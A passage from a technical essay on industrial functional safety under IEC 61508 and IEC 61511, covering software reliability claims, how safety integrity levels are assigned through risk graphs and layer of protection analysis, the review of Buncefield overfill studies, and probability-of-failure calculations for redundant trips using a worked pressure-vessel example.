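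The standard therefore applies the calculated targets to random hardware failures and relies on more rigorous engineering at each higher level to guard against systematic ones. Software developers write a requirements specification traceable to the safety requirements, follow defined stages, record the tests of every issued version, and control changes. Tables in Part 3 list techniques for each stage and grade them by level, from no recommendation to "highly recommended". For example, the probabilistic testing described above is highly recommended for validating software at SIL 4. The tables leave developers some choice, and University of Edinburgh's *ISO 61508 Development* (2024), a set of lecture slides, describes how developers fill them in for a particular application. It also calls many of the techniques in Part 7 outdated.

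The 2010 edition added a separate scale for protection against systematic failures, called systematic capability, which runs from SC 1 to SC 4. A device rated SC 2 was developed by a process that meets the standard's SIL 2 requirements against systematic failures, and the rating holds only if users follow the device's safety manual. The vessel's trip needs both a PFD below 0.01 and parts with the required systematic capability.

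Nothing from the second requirement enters the calculation for the first. With the failure rate used earlier, the trip has a calculated PFD of 0.0066, which includes no contribution from software. If the noise filter is in the program, the true figure is about 0.027, which is SIL 1, but the certificate would still show SIL 2 for both hardware and software. The standard was written with this gap in mind and relies on the graded techniques to keep it small.

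### What the techniques earn

Nobody has shown how low the recommended techniques keep the risk of failure from design errors. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument after twenty years and found little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the chances of success. They thought graded good practice reasonable in principle, but were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what they could claim after following the practices for a given SIL. Better records could have helped. For instance, developers increasingly used mathematical proof to check programs, but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

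They also made a more basic objection. Most of the techniques aim to avoid or remove errors. If they succeed completely, the program never fails from a design error, but if one error remains, the program's failure probability depends on how often the plant produces the inputs that trigger it. The noise filter could matter in 2% of demands at one plant and in none at another, even if the same developers followed the same tables for both. A rigorous process is therefore evidence about the chance that the program has no errors, but it is hard to see how it could also show that the failure probability lies between 0.001 and 0.01.

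*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes Leveson as saying that "Software-related accidents are usually caused by flawed requirements". A technique that makes code match its specification cannot help when the specification is wrong, as it was for the batch reactor.

Daniels and Tudor nevertheless defend standards built on good process. Their evidence comes from aviation, where software developers follow the DO-178B standard or its successor, DO-178C. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote, and in nearly thirty years no passenger jet had been lost because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements correctly. They accept Leveson's point about requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software met its requirements, but those requirements made it push the nose down after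 one sensor failed.

This is good evidence. At an assumed 3,000 hours per jet per year, a fleet of 27,000 accumulates about 80 million hours a year. It would take nearly 40 years to reach the three billion hours needed to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The record therefore comes close to supporting such a claim for the average program in the fleet, but it counts only lost aircraft and pools many programs and versions. It also became available only after the aircraft had flown.

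The aviation standard DO-178C doesn't support the numbers in IEC 61508. It expressly states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate. Defenders of DO-178C can point to the record of aircraft in service as evidence that its practices work. An engineer who writes 0.0066 on the vessel's certificate is also claiming a specific probability of failure, which the aviation authorities declined to do.

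Experiments on individual techniques have mostly measured something other than failure rates. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial at Warwick in which three people looked for 48 errors planted in automotive designs, using human review, a commercial checking tool and a tool based on mathematical proof, which Tudor's company makes. All three methods found every planted error, but the proof tool was 60 to 80% faster and found one more error that nobody had planted. Even if the result is accurate, it concerns the effort needed to find errors, and estimating the finished program's failure rate would require different data.

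### Ways to earn a number

Faster computers have made statistical testing more practical since 1993. A simulator can now run very large numbers of demands, and testing is limited instead by how far the simulator and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. Requirements have also become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini contrast the failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand required of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, with 10⁻⁹ for a later reactor design. By the 3/p rule, the stricter figure would take three billion demands without a failure.

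Daniels and Tudor object to the rule's assumption that the probability of failure is the same in every trial. Many programs retain state from earlier runs. A counter that overflows on its 65,536th use will pass 65,535 tests and then fail. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without trouble, and fail the next day. Running a million copies for an hour each would count as a million hours of evidence but miss both faults.

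These examples are strong evidence against long claims for complicated programs, but weaker evidence against such claims for a simple trip. The two critics allow that the assumption may hold for an interlock whose logic keeps no memory, such as "Close the valve if the pressure exceeds 12 bar." The noise filter makes the program store the last accepted reading, so each test has to be a whole history of pressure instead of a single value. A tester who wants to use the 3/p rule therefore has good reason to keep the safety program simple.

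A "proven in use" claim relies on service history instead of tests. Under Annex D of IEC 61508-7, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, the claim needs 3,000 demands without failure for SIL 2 and 30,000 for SIL 3, both at 95% confidence. Each figure is ten times the minimum needed to fall within the band, because the annex uses the band's lowest failure probability. The history has to come from the same version of the software in similar use, with a reliable way of recording failures.

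The last condition is harder to meet than it seems. If 1,000 copies of the vessel's logic solver run for ten years with no reported failure, they accumulate nearly 88 million hours of operation. But if each plant has one demand in those ten years, the copies have met only 1,000 demands, and the rule supports a PFD of 0.003 at best. If plants report only one dangerous failure in ten, that limit rises to 0.03. Operators who restart the plant after a near miss without reporting it weaken the evidence for everyone. IEC has revised this annex for the third edition, with new wording, explanations and examples.

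Service history and tests can be combined with a judgement about the development process, and conservative Bayesian inference is a cautious way of doing so. Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that the program has no dangerous errors at all, and declines to say anything about how bad it might be otherwise. If an imperfect program would fail on a fraction p of demands, then after n demands without failure the probability that the next one fails is

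(1 − θ) p (1 − p)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The assessor then takes the value of p that makes this largest. A program with a large p would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a tiny p would rarely fail in future, so the worst case lies near p = 1/n. With 3,000 good demands, the result is 0.000013 for θ = 0.9 and 0.000093 for θ = 0.5. With θ = 0 the method gives no useful limit, because the assessor's beliefs then do not rule out a program that has succeeded only by luck.

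Both results are much lower than the 0.001 that the 3/p rule gives for the same 3,000 demands, and the improvement comes from θ. The method's main advantage over a table of techniques is that an assessor has to write down a value for θ, such as 0.9, and defend it. A sound defence would need records of how many similar programs proved free of dangerous errors over their working lives, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that such records were missing. Confident figures are also suspect in general. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) reports work with Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo and observes that long, expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong. For the vessel, removing the noise filter might be better than arguing about θ.

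## The four safety integrity levels and how a required level is assigned

The owner has to derive the SIL 2 requirement for the vessel's trip from the hazard, the other protection on the vessel and the risk the company will tolerate. The four levels, and the methods for choosing between them, developed from German and American standards that the IEC later drew on.

### From eight German classes to four levels

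Pepperl+Fuchs' *On the Safe Side* (2022), an interview with two specialists at the German sensor maker, traces official German rules for plant safety devices back to 1966. In the 1980s a preliminary standard, DIN V 19250, introduced the risk graph, a branching diagram that an assessor follows, describing the hazard in words, to reach one of eight requirement classes. *Requirement class (AK)*, a glossary entry by the relay maker Dold, defines the class as essentially the extent of the damage multiplied by its probability. The class indicated how much care the protection needed, but it gave designers no failure probability to check the finished trip against. The eight classes later led to the four SILs.

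The American standard came from ISA, now the International Society of Automation. Its committee initially planned in the 1980s to cover only logic solvers that run software, but added sensors and valves in the early 1990s. This mattered a great deal because, in the illustrative split given earlier, the logic solver accounts for only 2% of the trip's PFD and the valve for 78%. ISA published the standard, S84.01, in February 1996. It ties each level to a band of failure probability, stops at SIL 3, and covers a system's whole life from the first hazard study to later modifications.

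IEC 61508, issued in parts between 1998 and 2000, extended the levels to all industries and added SIL 4. For choosing a level, IEC (1998) offered a risk graph, a matrix of severity against likelihood, and a numerical method, but warned that the example graph and matrix only illustrated general principles. IEC (2003), the corresponding part of IEC 61511, included layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the failure probabilities of successive safeguards. IEC added LOPA to IEC 61508 in 2010. The 2016 second edition of IEC 61511 added a version of LOPA that works with a risk matrix, as the contents list of its European edition, *EN 61511-3* (2017), shows.

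ISA adopted IEC 61511 in 2004 with one added sentence, and adopted the second edition almost word for word in 2018. By then OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, had accepted the first two editions of the ISA standard as good engineering practice, so American plants had a strong reason to follow them.

### Giving the function the gap

Teams follow much the same steps whichever method they use. They list what could go wrong and estimate how often each hazard would cause harm without the safety function. They then compare that frequency with a tolerable one to determine how much the function must reduce it.

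The hazard is that the control system fails, the pressure rises above 16 bar and the vessel bursts. An alarm at 10 bar, which the earlier calculations left out, gives the operator a chance to close the feed by hand before the trip acts. The figures are again illustrative and assume that a burst kills anyone nearby.

| Step | Figure | Frequency so far |
|---|---|---|
| The control system fails and the pressure climbs | 0.1 per year | 0.1 per year |
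| The operator misses the alarm | 1 time in 10 | 0.01 per year |
| Somebody is near the vessel | 20% of the time | 0.002 per year |

Without the trip, the vessel would kill someone about once in 500 years. The company tolerates 0.00001 such deaths a year, or one in 100,000 years. The required PFD is therefore

0.00001 / 0.002 = 0.005,

a risk reduction factor of 200.

This lies in SIL 2, which runs from 0.001 to just below 0.01, but only a PFD of 0.005 or lower is good enough. The trip with the worse valve and yearly tests is also SIL 2, with a PFD of 0.0066. With that trip, the frequency of fatal accidents at the vessel would be 0.000013 a year, about a third higher than the company tolerates. The specification should therefore give the required PFD of 0.005 as well as the level. Designers still need the level because it determines how rigorous the software and engineering work must be.

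Beale and Dunford avoid this trap by assuming that each system only just reaches its level. Their paper, *Implementation of the IEC61508 Standard on a Chemical Plant Upgrade Project*, describes early projects at a Ciba site in Bradford, England. For a reactor with 0.1 demands a year, SIL 2 emergency cooling and a SIL 1 relief system, they calculate 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 runaway accidents a year. On the same assumption, a SIL 2 trip would leave the vessel at 0.00002 deaths a year, twice the tolerable figure. A company that specified only levels, with no PFD, would therefore have to ask for SIL 3.

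The result is also correct only if the list of causes is complete. Suppose that a blocked outlet could raise the pressure once in 50 years, and that the pressure would rise too fast for the operator to respond. This would add 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 deaths a year, bringing the total to 0.006 and the required PFD down to 0.0017. A team that overlooked the blockage would build a trip with a PFD three times too high, even if its arithmetic was correct.

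### The risk graph

A plant may have hundreds of safety functions, and a risk graph lets a team assign a level to each in a few minutes. The IEC version has four parameters: the consequence of the hazardous event (C), how much of the time people are exposed to the danger (F), whether they could avoid it (P), and how often the event would happen without the safety function (W). The assessor chooses a category for each parameter and follows the graph's branches to a level.

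The table below shows part of an invented graph. It covers hazards that could kill one person who has no chance of escape, and it uses the vessel's tolerable frequency of 0.00001 a year.

| People present | Event once in 1,000 to 100 years | Event once in 100 to 10 years | Event once in 10 years to once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% of the time | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| More than 10% of the time | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

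Each level is calculated from values near the middle of the ranges. The lower left cell uses 0.003 events a year with people present 30% of the time, which gives about 0.001 deaths a year and a required PFD of 0.01. The trip's PFD has to be lower than that, so the cell contains SIL 2. Other parts of the graph would cover minor injuries and multiple deaths, or lower the level by one where people could usually escape.

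Without the trip, the vessel would burst once in 100 years, and people are there 20% of the time, so the graph gives SIL 2. But the vessel is at the edge of its column in the graph. If the team raised its estimate of control failures from 0.1 to 0.11 a year, the graph would give SIL 3, although the required PFD would fall only from 0.005 to 0.0045. If the estimate stayed at 0.1 but people were present 9% of the time, the graph would give SIL 1. The required PFD would then be 0.011, but a SIL 1 trip may have a PFD up to nine times as high.

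A more cautious company could use the worst value in each range instead of the middle one. The lower left cell would then assume 0.01 events a year with somebody always present, and its level would rise to SIL 3. All the other levels would also rise by one, which would put the cell already at SIL 4 above the highest level. Checking that a graph's levels leave a tolerable risk is called calibration. Omron's *What Factors Should I Take Into Account* warns that the example figures in IEC 61508 are not definitive and may not make a particular plant safe enough. A company that copies the example graph accepts a tolerable risk that somebody else chose, probably without knowing what it is.

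Beale and Dunford had the same difficulty with the severity matrix. They found the standard's three-by-three version too restrictive for a site with many kinds of hazard. They recommended a five-by-five matrix linked to the company's own risk criteria, with fault trees for complex hazards. They had not used the risk graph.

### Layer of protection analysis

LOPA keeps the numbers that a risk graph sorts into categories, and the vessel calculation above is a small example. The control failure is an initiating event, the operator's response to the alarm is a protection layer, and the presence of people is a conditional modifier, a factor that affects the harm without preventing the burst. With several initiating events, the analyst calculates

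total frequency = Σ (frequency of the event × failure probabilities of the layers that work against it × conditional modifiers)

and divides the tolerable frequency by the total to find the PFD for the new function.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) lists the four conditions in IEC 61511 for counting something as a protection layer. It must be designed for the specific hazardous event, be independent of the other layers, be dependable against both random and systematic failures, and allow regular checks. It must also be complete, so an alarm layer includes the level or pressure sensor, the alarm, the operator, and whatever the operator uses to stop the flow. If the vessel's alarm hardware failed one time in ten and the operator one time in ten, the layer would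 fail with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, and the trip would need a PFD of 0.0026. The one-in-ten figure in the running example therefore has to include both hardware and operator failures.

When an ordinary control system acts as a protection layer, IEC 61511 allows a risk reduction factor of at most ten. As mentioned earlier, the system can't be assumed to have fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or 0.0876 a year. This limit applies to the complete control function. In an example from Chambers and Pearson, the sensor fails 3.5 times per million hours, the logic solver 1.5 times and the valve 5 times. Each rate is below the limit, but they add up to 10 per million hours, which only just meets it. The vessel's 0.1 control failures a year is about as optimistic as the standard permits.

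### Who decides what is tolerable

The tolerable frequency is usually the company's own figure. Beale and Dunford write that individual organisations define their criteria to meet their objectives, much as ICI did in the 1970s. The vessel's 0.00001 a year equals the chance of death that ICI allowed a worker from any single risk, but the vessel's figure covers everyone who might be nearby, not one worker. If four workers share equally the 20% of the time that somebody is near the vessel, each has a 0.0000025 chance a year of dying in a burst. But a worker who spends time near many such vessels faces the combined risk from all of them. Chambers and Pearson therefore want every study to state whether its target applies to one scenario, one person or society as a whole.

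In Britain, the owner may have to reduce the risk further even after meeting the company's figure. HSE considers a worker's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 per year in all but exceptional cases, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million per year. Between these limits, the owner must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding protection until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

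The vessel's risk lies in this middle region. Suppose a second shutdown valve costs £20,000 over 25 years and lowers the trip's PFD from 0.005 to 0.001. The valve would prevent 0.002 × 0.004 × 25 = 0.0002 deaths. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, that benefit is worth £400, and even ten times that amount would not justify the valve. But a burst also wrecks equipment, whether or not anyone is near, and over the same period the valve would prevent 0.01 × 0.004 × 25 = 0.001 bursts. If each burst would cause £50 million of damage, preventing them is worth £50,000 and the company should buy the valve. Chambers and Pearson say that a cost-benefit analysis should count all such avoided costs. The required PFD of 0.005 is therefore an upper limit, and the company may have to go below it.

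### Fifteen studies of one kind of accident

After a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at Buncefield, north of London, in 2005, a joint group of regulators and companies asked British fuel depots to set safety integrity levels for their overfill protection. The group proposed LOPA as the common method and gave operators until June 2007, according to UKOPA (2008), a draft from an association of pipeline operators. HSE gave 15 of the resulting studies to its laboratory. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) tabulated all 15 and examined seven in detail, calling the companies A to G, in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (HSE report RR716).

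The studies all concerned the overfilling of tanks with flammable liquid, yet their figures were far apart.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events per year | 0.000235 | 11.8 | 50,000 |
| Combined conditional modifiers | 0.0004 | 0.07 | 170 |
| Combined failure probability of existing layers | 0.001 | 0.19 | 190 |
| Serious accidents per year with existing layers | 0.000000019 | 0.0019 | 100,000 |

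Some of the spread reflects real differences between the depots, which handled different fuels and had anywhere from a few dozen to more than a thousand deliveries a year. Analysts also drew the line between a cause and a protection layer in different places, which inflates the first ratio. The last row is a fairer comparison because each analyst had counted everything by then. Even without the two lowest studies, the results in that row differ by a factor of about 1,000. The review's tables also contain mistakes, including a probability of death of 10 and one study with more accidents after protection than before. The table above leaves out both.

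Company D's study shows how an analyst could reach very low frequencies. For a ship arriving with more fuel than its documents state, the analyst multiplied four deliveries a year by a probability of 0.01 that the ship carries too much, 0.001 that an independent check misses it, 0.75 that the tank operator misses the rising level, 0.001 that a second operator at the tank misses it too, and one-ninth for the tank in question. The result was 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or once in 300 million years. Chambers and colleagues point out that both operators rely on the same tank gauge, so one fault could mislead them both. At Company B, by contrast, analysts studied the operators' tasks individually and estimated that staff would miscalculate the free space in a tank nine times a year.

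Human error probabilities copied from IEC 61511 without checking whether they suited the site were the commonest problem in all 15 studies. Chambers and colleagues found other errors that a second reader could have caught:

- Company B took some figures from a worked example in the official guidance, which were fictitious because the example only demonstrated the method. It also used reliability data for a different model of controller.
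- Company E stated that it tested a level gauge yearly but calculated with a monthly interval, so the PFD came out at 0.00037 instead of 0.0045. Its ignition probability of 0.08 came from data on offshore blowouts.
- Company G multiplied its risk by 0.2 for staff training and 0.5 for fire alarms and emergency procedures. Neither belongs in a LOPA, and removing them makes the risk ten times higher.

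When Chambers and colleagues put more realistic values into Company B's study, the required level rose from SIL 2 to SIL 3. They acknowledge that some of their criticisms may be wrong because they worked from documents without visiting the sites. HSE also chose which studies to send, and 15 are too few to estimate how common such errors are across the industry. But the sample does show that two competent-looking studies of similar tanks can differ by several orders of magnitude.

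### Layers that fail together

Many of the errors were double counting. Company A's analyst reduced the frequency of an overfill by a factor of ten because an operator watches the level during the transfer, then credited the operator again, as a protection layer, for watching the level gauge. Other analysts cited a small workforce as the reason few people would be near the tank, and again as the reason few of those people would die.

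The same mistake is easy to make on the vessel. The calculation assumes that the alarm still works when the control system fails. Suppose that the alarm takes its reading from the control system's transmitter, and that half of the control failures are frozen readings while the other half are jammed valves. The alarm is useless against a frozen reading, so the pressure reaches the trip

0.05 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.055 times a year

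instead of 0.01. The required PFD becomes 0.0009, which is SIL 3. A separate transmitter for the alarm might well cost less than a SIL 3 trip.

One person's error can also make another's more likely. Chambers and Pearson describe a study in which two operators checked a tank's level, each with an error probability of 0.001, and the analyst multiplied these to get one in a million. If the second operator trusts the first and misses half of his mistakes, the probability that both fail is 0.0005, which is 500 times higher. Chambers and Pearson also report that HSE's specialists already considered 0.001 very low for a single operator.

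Chambers and Pearson suggest reading conditional modifiers as a sequence, so that the probability of death means the probability given that somebody is there when the vapour explodes. For the vessel, the probability that somebody is nearby when the pressure is too high could be much higher than 20% if the operator responds to an alarm by sending a technician to look at the control valve. If somebody were always present, the trip would need a PFD of 0.001.

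### Working back from the wanted level

An analyst who wants a cheaper trip can lower the required level without making an obvious error. In the vessel calculation, changing the operator's failures from one in ten to one in 20 and the presence of people from 20% to 10% gives 0.0005 deaths a year and a required PFD of 0.02, which is SIL 1. Few reviewers could prove either new figure wrong. Doubling both original figures and the rate of control failures instead gives a required PFD of 0.0006, which is SIL 3. The required level can therefore range from SIL 1 to SIL 3 when each input is uncertain by a factor of two.

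RR716 does not find that analysts started from a desired answer, but its tables give some reason to suspect it. Eleven of the 15 studies arrived at SIL 2 despite very different inputs. In the review's own calculation of the remaining gap, only two of those 11 needed SIL 2, while eight needed less and one needed more. Company B's consultant had left out a second alarm that the review's calculation included, which explains part of the mismatch. Company D's case is harder to explain innocently. Its calculation gave a required PFD of 0.076, which is SIL 1, but its consultant recommended an automatic system with a PFD of 0.005. Chambers and colleagues were not certain why, but supposed that the consultant was allowing for poor data and the ALARP duty.

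If the consultants did have SIL 2 in mind, they mostly erred on the side of safety. The official investigation had called for high-integrity protection and HSE preferred automatic shut-off, so a recommendation of SIL 2 was unlikely to cause trouble with the regulator. Chambers and colleagues approved of the recommendations because the calculations were so uncertain. This caution was sensible for fuel tanks, but it means that engineers' and regulators' judgement largely determined the level, and LOPA was used afterwards to produce a number. A company without a recent disaster or an attentive regulator could as easily be under pressure to choose a lower level.

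### Calibration and review

Defenders of these methods can reply that the errors came from inexperienced users working to a deadline, and that better guidance and review would remove many of them. Official guidance on LOPA for fuel tanks followed in December 2009, and the regulators then asked the 50 British sites with tanks of this kind for new studies. The contents list in IEC (2016) shows that the second edition of IEC 61511 has sections on who should take part in a risk graph assessment, how to document it and how to calibrate the graph.

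Chambers and Pearson reported on that second round and found that more studies gave evidence for their figures than in the first. Double counting, unsupported error probabilities and incomplete protection layers were still common. One engineer could justify his error probabilities only by saying that his company had always used them. None of the studies listed a human factors specialist among its participants, although operators' mistakes dominated many of the results. Chambers and Pearson recommend that someone who took no part in a study review it before the company relies on it.

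The defenders' reply is reasonable, since an independent reviewer would probably have noticed the fictitious data and the monthly test interval. Review is less likely to settle whether an operator misses one alarm in 10 or one in 20, because both sides may lack records. Neither report measures how much the spread narrowed. That would require giving the same plant to several teams before and after training and comparing the levels they chose.

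An analyst can at least test how much a disputed input matters by changing it and repeating the calculation. Only one of the 15 studies in RR716 did so, and it varied a single input. Where evidence is missing, Chambers and Pearson advise using a conservative value. If the vessel's owner had no records of alarm response or of who works near the vessel, and therefore doubled both figures, the required PFD would be 0.00125, which is four times stricter than 0.005 but still within SIL 2.

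## Calculating whether a safety function meets its target

The designers of the vessel's trip must show by calculation that its PFD is 0.005 or lower. Under IEC 61511, the PFD of each function must not exceed its specified target, and "This shall be verified by calculation" (quoted in King's *Assessment of High Integrity Instrumented Protective Arrangements*, a 2008 case study from the engineering firm ABB).

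The usual method comes from Annex B of IEC 61508-6. An engineer draws the function as a chain of three blocks (sensor, logic solver and final element), calculates a PFD for each and adds them. The sum double-counts cases in which two blocks have failed at once, so HSE considers it valid only for small PFDs.

Earlier calculations gave a rate of 1.5 hidden dangerous failures per million hours for the whole trip. Suppose better data show that the valve alone fails at that rate. With yearly tests, each part's PFD is half its failure rate times 8,760 hours, as derived earlier. All the rates are illustrative.

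| Part | Hidden dangerous failures per million hours | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 0.3 | 0.0013 |
| Logic solver | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| Shutdown valve | 1.5 | 0.0066 |
| Whole trip | 1.85 | 0.0081 |

The trip is in SIL 2 but misses its target of 0.005. The valve contributes 0.0066, four fifths of the total, so the trip would miss the target even with a perfect transmitter and logic solver. Testing everything every six months would halve the total to 0.0041, which meets the target, but a full test of the valve stops the feed, so the owner may prefer to spend money on equipment instead.

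### Faults that the trip detects itself

The transmitter's rate of 0.3 hidden dangerous failures per million hours already accounts for its self-tests. Its total dangerous failure rate is 0.75 per million hours, and the self-tests detect 60% of those failures. Without them, the transmitter's PFD would be 0.0033 and the whole trip's would be 0.0101, just inside SIL 1.

Rausand distinguishes between reference tests, which check one device against known characteristics such as its voltage or signal timing, and comparison tests, which check two devices against each other. A transmitter frozen at 8 bar can pass a reference test, but comparing it with a second transmitter on the same vessel would reveal the fault as soon as the pressure changed. Duplicated equipment can therefore raise diagnostic coverage as well as provide a spare.

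IEC 61508-6 combines hidden and detected failures in an average downtime for each dangerous failure:

t = (λ_DU/λ_D)(τ/2 + MRT) + (λ_DD/λ_D) × MTTR.

Here λ_DU is the rate of hidden failures, λ_DD is the rate of detected failures, and λ_D is their sum. MRT is the mean repair time after a proof test reveals a failure, and MTTR is the mean time to restore the device after diagnostics reveal one. The PFD is λ_D × t. If each type of repair takes eight hours, the transmitter's average downtime per failure, t, is 1,760 hours and its PFD is 0.0013. Detected failures contribute only 0.000004 of that.

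Detected faults contribute so little because the formula assumes that somebody acts on the alarm. If the logic solver shuts the feed when it detects the fault, the fault adds nothing to the PFD, because the vessel is already in its safe state. If the plant keeps running instead, the formula assumes that technicians finish the repair within a set time. The vessel has no working trip until they do, so the owner needs a limit on the repair time and some other protection meanwhile.

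Repairs sometimes take longer than assumed. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, found that oil and gas facilities normally corrected detected failures within a few days but in several cases took weeks. A repair time of 30 days would add 0.0003 to the PFD of the vessel's transmitter, a quarter of what its hidden failures contribute.

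With two channels, the plant can also run on the working one while technicians repair the other. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, compare the repair options for a pair of devices that each have one hidden failure per million hours, yearly tests and a repair time of one month. Hidden failures give the pair a PFD of 0.000026. Disconnecting both devices for every repair adds 0.0015, nearly 60 times that amount. Leaving the good device in service adds about 0.000007, and stopping the plant adds nothing. (The slides give 0.000037 instead of 0.000007, but that figure omits the probability that a device has failed in the first place.)

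### Two valves instead of one

The valve accounts for most of the total, so suppose the designers add a second shutdown valve to the feed line, in series with the first. Closing either valve stops the feed. Engineers write this arrangement as 1oo2, short for "one out of two".

If the valves fail independently, the probability that both have failed by a time t after the last test is (λt)². Its average over the test interval is

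(1/τ) ∫₀^τ (λt)² dt = (λτ)²/3.

Squaring the average PFD of one valve would give (λτ)²/4, which is too low because both valves are most likely to be in a failed state during the same part of the interval, just before the next test. For the vessel, the correct formula gives an average PFD of 0.000058, a hundred times lower than for one valve.

The two valves are not independent, however. They may come from the same batch, share an air supply or suffer from the same technician's mistake. The usual way to allow for this is to assume that a fraction β of each valve's failure rate comes from causes that disable both. Lundteigen and Rausand treat these common cause failures as one extra component in the chain, with failure rate βλ. The pair then has

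PFD(1oo2) ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2.

With a β of 10%, the independent term is 0.00005 and the common cause term is 0.00066. The two valves together therefore have a PFD of 0.0007, compared with 0.00006 if their failures were fully independent. The trip's total is 0.0022, which meets the target. A second transmitter lowers the total further.

| Design | Transmitters | Logic solver | Valves | Total PFD |
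|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transmitter, one valve | 0.00131 | 0.00022 | 0.00657 | 0.0081 |
| One transmitter, two valves | 0.00131 | 0.00022 | 0.00070 | 0.0022 |
| Two transmitters, two valves | 0.00013 | 0.00022 | 0.00070 | 0.00106 |
| The same, tested every six months | 0.00007 | 0.00011 | 0.00034 | 0.0005 |

The third design just misses the SIL 3 range, which begins below 0.001, and the last design falls within that range. To qualify for SIL 3, a design must also meet the rules on minimum redundancy and systematic capability.

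Three transmitters can vote 2oo3, so that the trip acts when any two of them read high. The function fails when two of the three have failed. There are three possible pairs, each contributing (λτ)²/3, so

PFD(2oo3) ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ/2.

For the vessel's transmitters this gives 0.00014, almost the same as for two transmitters voting 1oo2. The third transmitter helps by preventing one faulty high reading from stopping the plant.

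The common cause term limits how low the PFD can go in all these designs. A third valve in series would reduce the independent term almost to zero, but the valves' PFD would fall only from 0.00070 to 0.00066. To lower it further, the designers have to reduce β, the failure rate or the test interval. IEC 61508-6 adjusts β for larger groups, which lowers the limit somewhat but not to zero, because a shared cause is less likely to disable three valves out of three than two out of two.

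King's case study shows the size of this effect for a high-pressure trip at a British chemical site, which was replacing the trip's pressure switches with two transmitters and a safety computer. Either of two valves could stop the dangerous reactant, and technicians tested the trip every three months. Independent failures alone gave the new design a PFD of 0.00005, which is in the SIL 4 band. Common cause failures, with a β of 15%, added 0.00157, which put the trip in SIL 2. The total of 0.00162 was still lower than the old design's 0.00268, but a calculation without common cause failures would have understated the new PFD by a factor of about 30.

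### Where β comes from

β largely determines the PFD of redundant equipment, so designers need a good estimate of it. Most estimates come from checklists. According to Hauge and colleagues, an early method by Humphreys in 1987 scored eight factors in design, operation and environment, with weights based on expert judgement, and gave values between 0.01% and 30%. IEC 61508-6 has about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation, different technologies, maintenance procedures, training, and control of temperature and humidity. The total score determines β, which ranges from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves and from 0.5% to 5% for logic solvers.

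Hauge and colleagues criticise the checklist for responding too little to real improvements. An engineer usually has to improve several answers before β moves to the next value, so separating two redundant devices may leave it unchanged. Some questions are also hard to answer while the plant is still being designed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), workshop slides from a cross-industry group, says that engineers typically take the most conservative value without a proper evaluation.

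Field evidence suggests that even this value may not be conservative. The SINTEF team and plant staff reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian facilities, looking for failures of similar equipment that had the same cause and came to light at about the same time.

| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Failures that shared a cause with others | Suggested β | Value in the 2013 handbook |
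|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |

The suggested values are two to four times those in the Norwegian industry's handbook, and all exceed the checklist's maximum of 10%. But they depend heavily on how the team counted failures. The 68 valve failures came from 12 events. Dividing 68 by 279 gives a β of 24%. Counting each event as a pair of failures, however many valves it disabled, gives 10%. A third method, which weights each event by its size relative to an assumed group, gives 16%. The team chose 12%.

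A single event can also greatly affect the estimates. For level transmitters, 13 of 54 hidden failures (24%) had shared causes, but nine of those 13 came from one event. Without that event, the share would be 9%. Estimates for shutdown valves ranged from 5% to 40% across the six facilities.

The data also differ slightly from what a designer needs, which is how often a valve and its spare fail together. Most shutdown valves in the study worked alone, so failures of two valves in different parts of a plant could count as a common cause failure even though neither was a spare for the other. Two valves side by side might be more likely to fail together than these were, or less likely if their designers had taken precautions.

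Many of the causes were design errors. Nineteen valves closed too slowly because their hydraulic connections were badly designed, and 11 were the wrong type, opening on a loss of power when the plant needed them to close. These are systematic failures, which the PFD normally leaves out. A β taken from such records includes some of them, which makes the result more realistic, but an engineer who has checked that the vessel's valves are the right type could reasonably argue for a lower β.

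The disagreement over β does not affect whether the vessel's safety function, with two transmitters and two valves, meets the required 0.005. The total is 0.0007 if the valves' β is 5%, 0.0012 if it is 12%, and 0.0030 if it is 40%. A claim of SIL 3, however, would depend on the valves' β, which nobody can establish for a plant before it has run for years.

### Tests that miss failures

All the figures so far assume that a proof test finds every hidden failure. Proof test coverage is the fraction that it does find. The rest stay in the equipment until someone replaces it or restores it to as-new condition, so their average duration depends on that much longer interval, T₂. For a single valve with coverage c,

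PFD = cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT₂/2.

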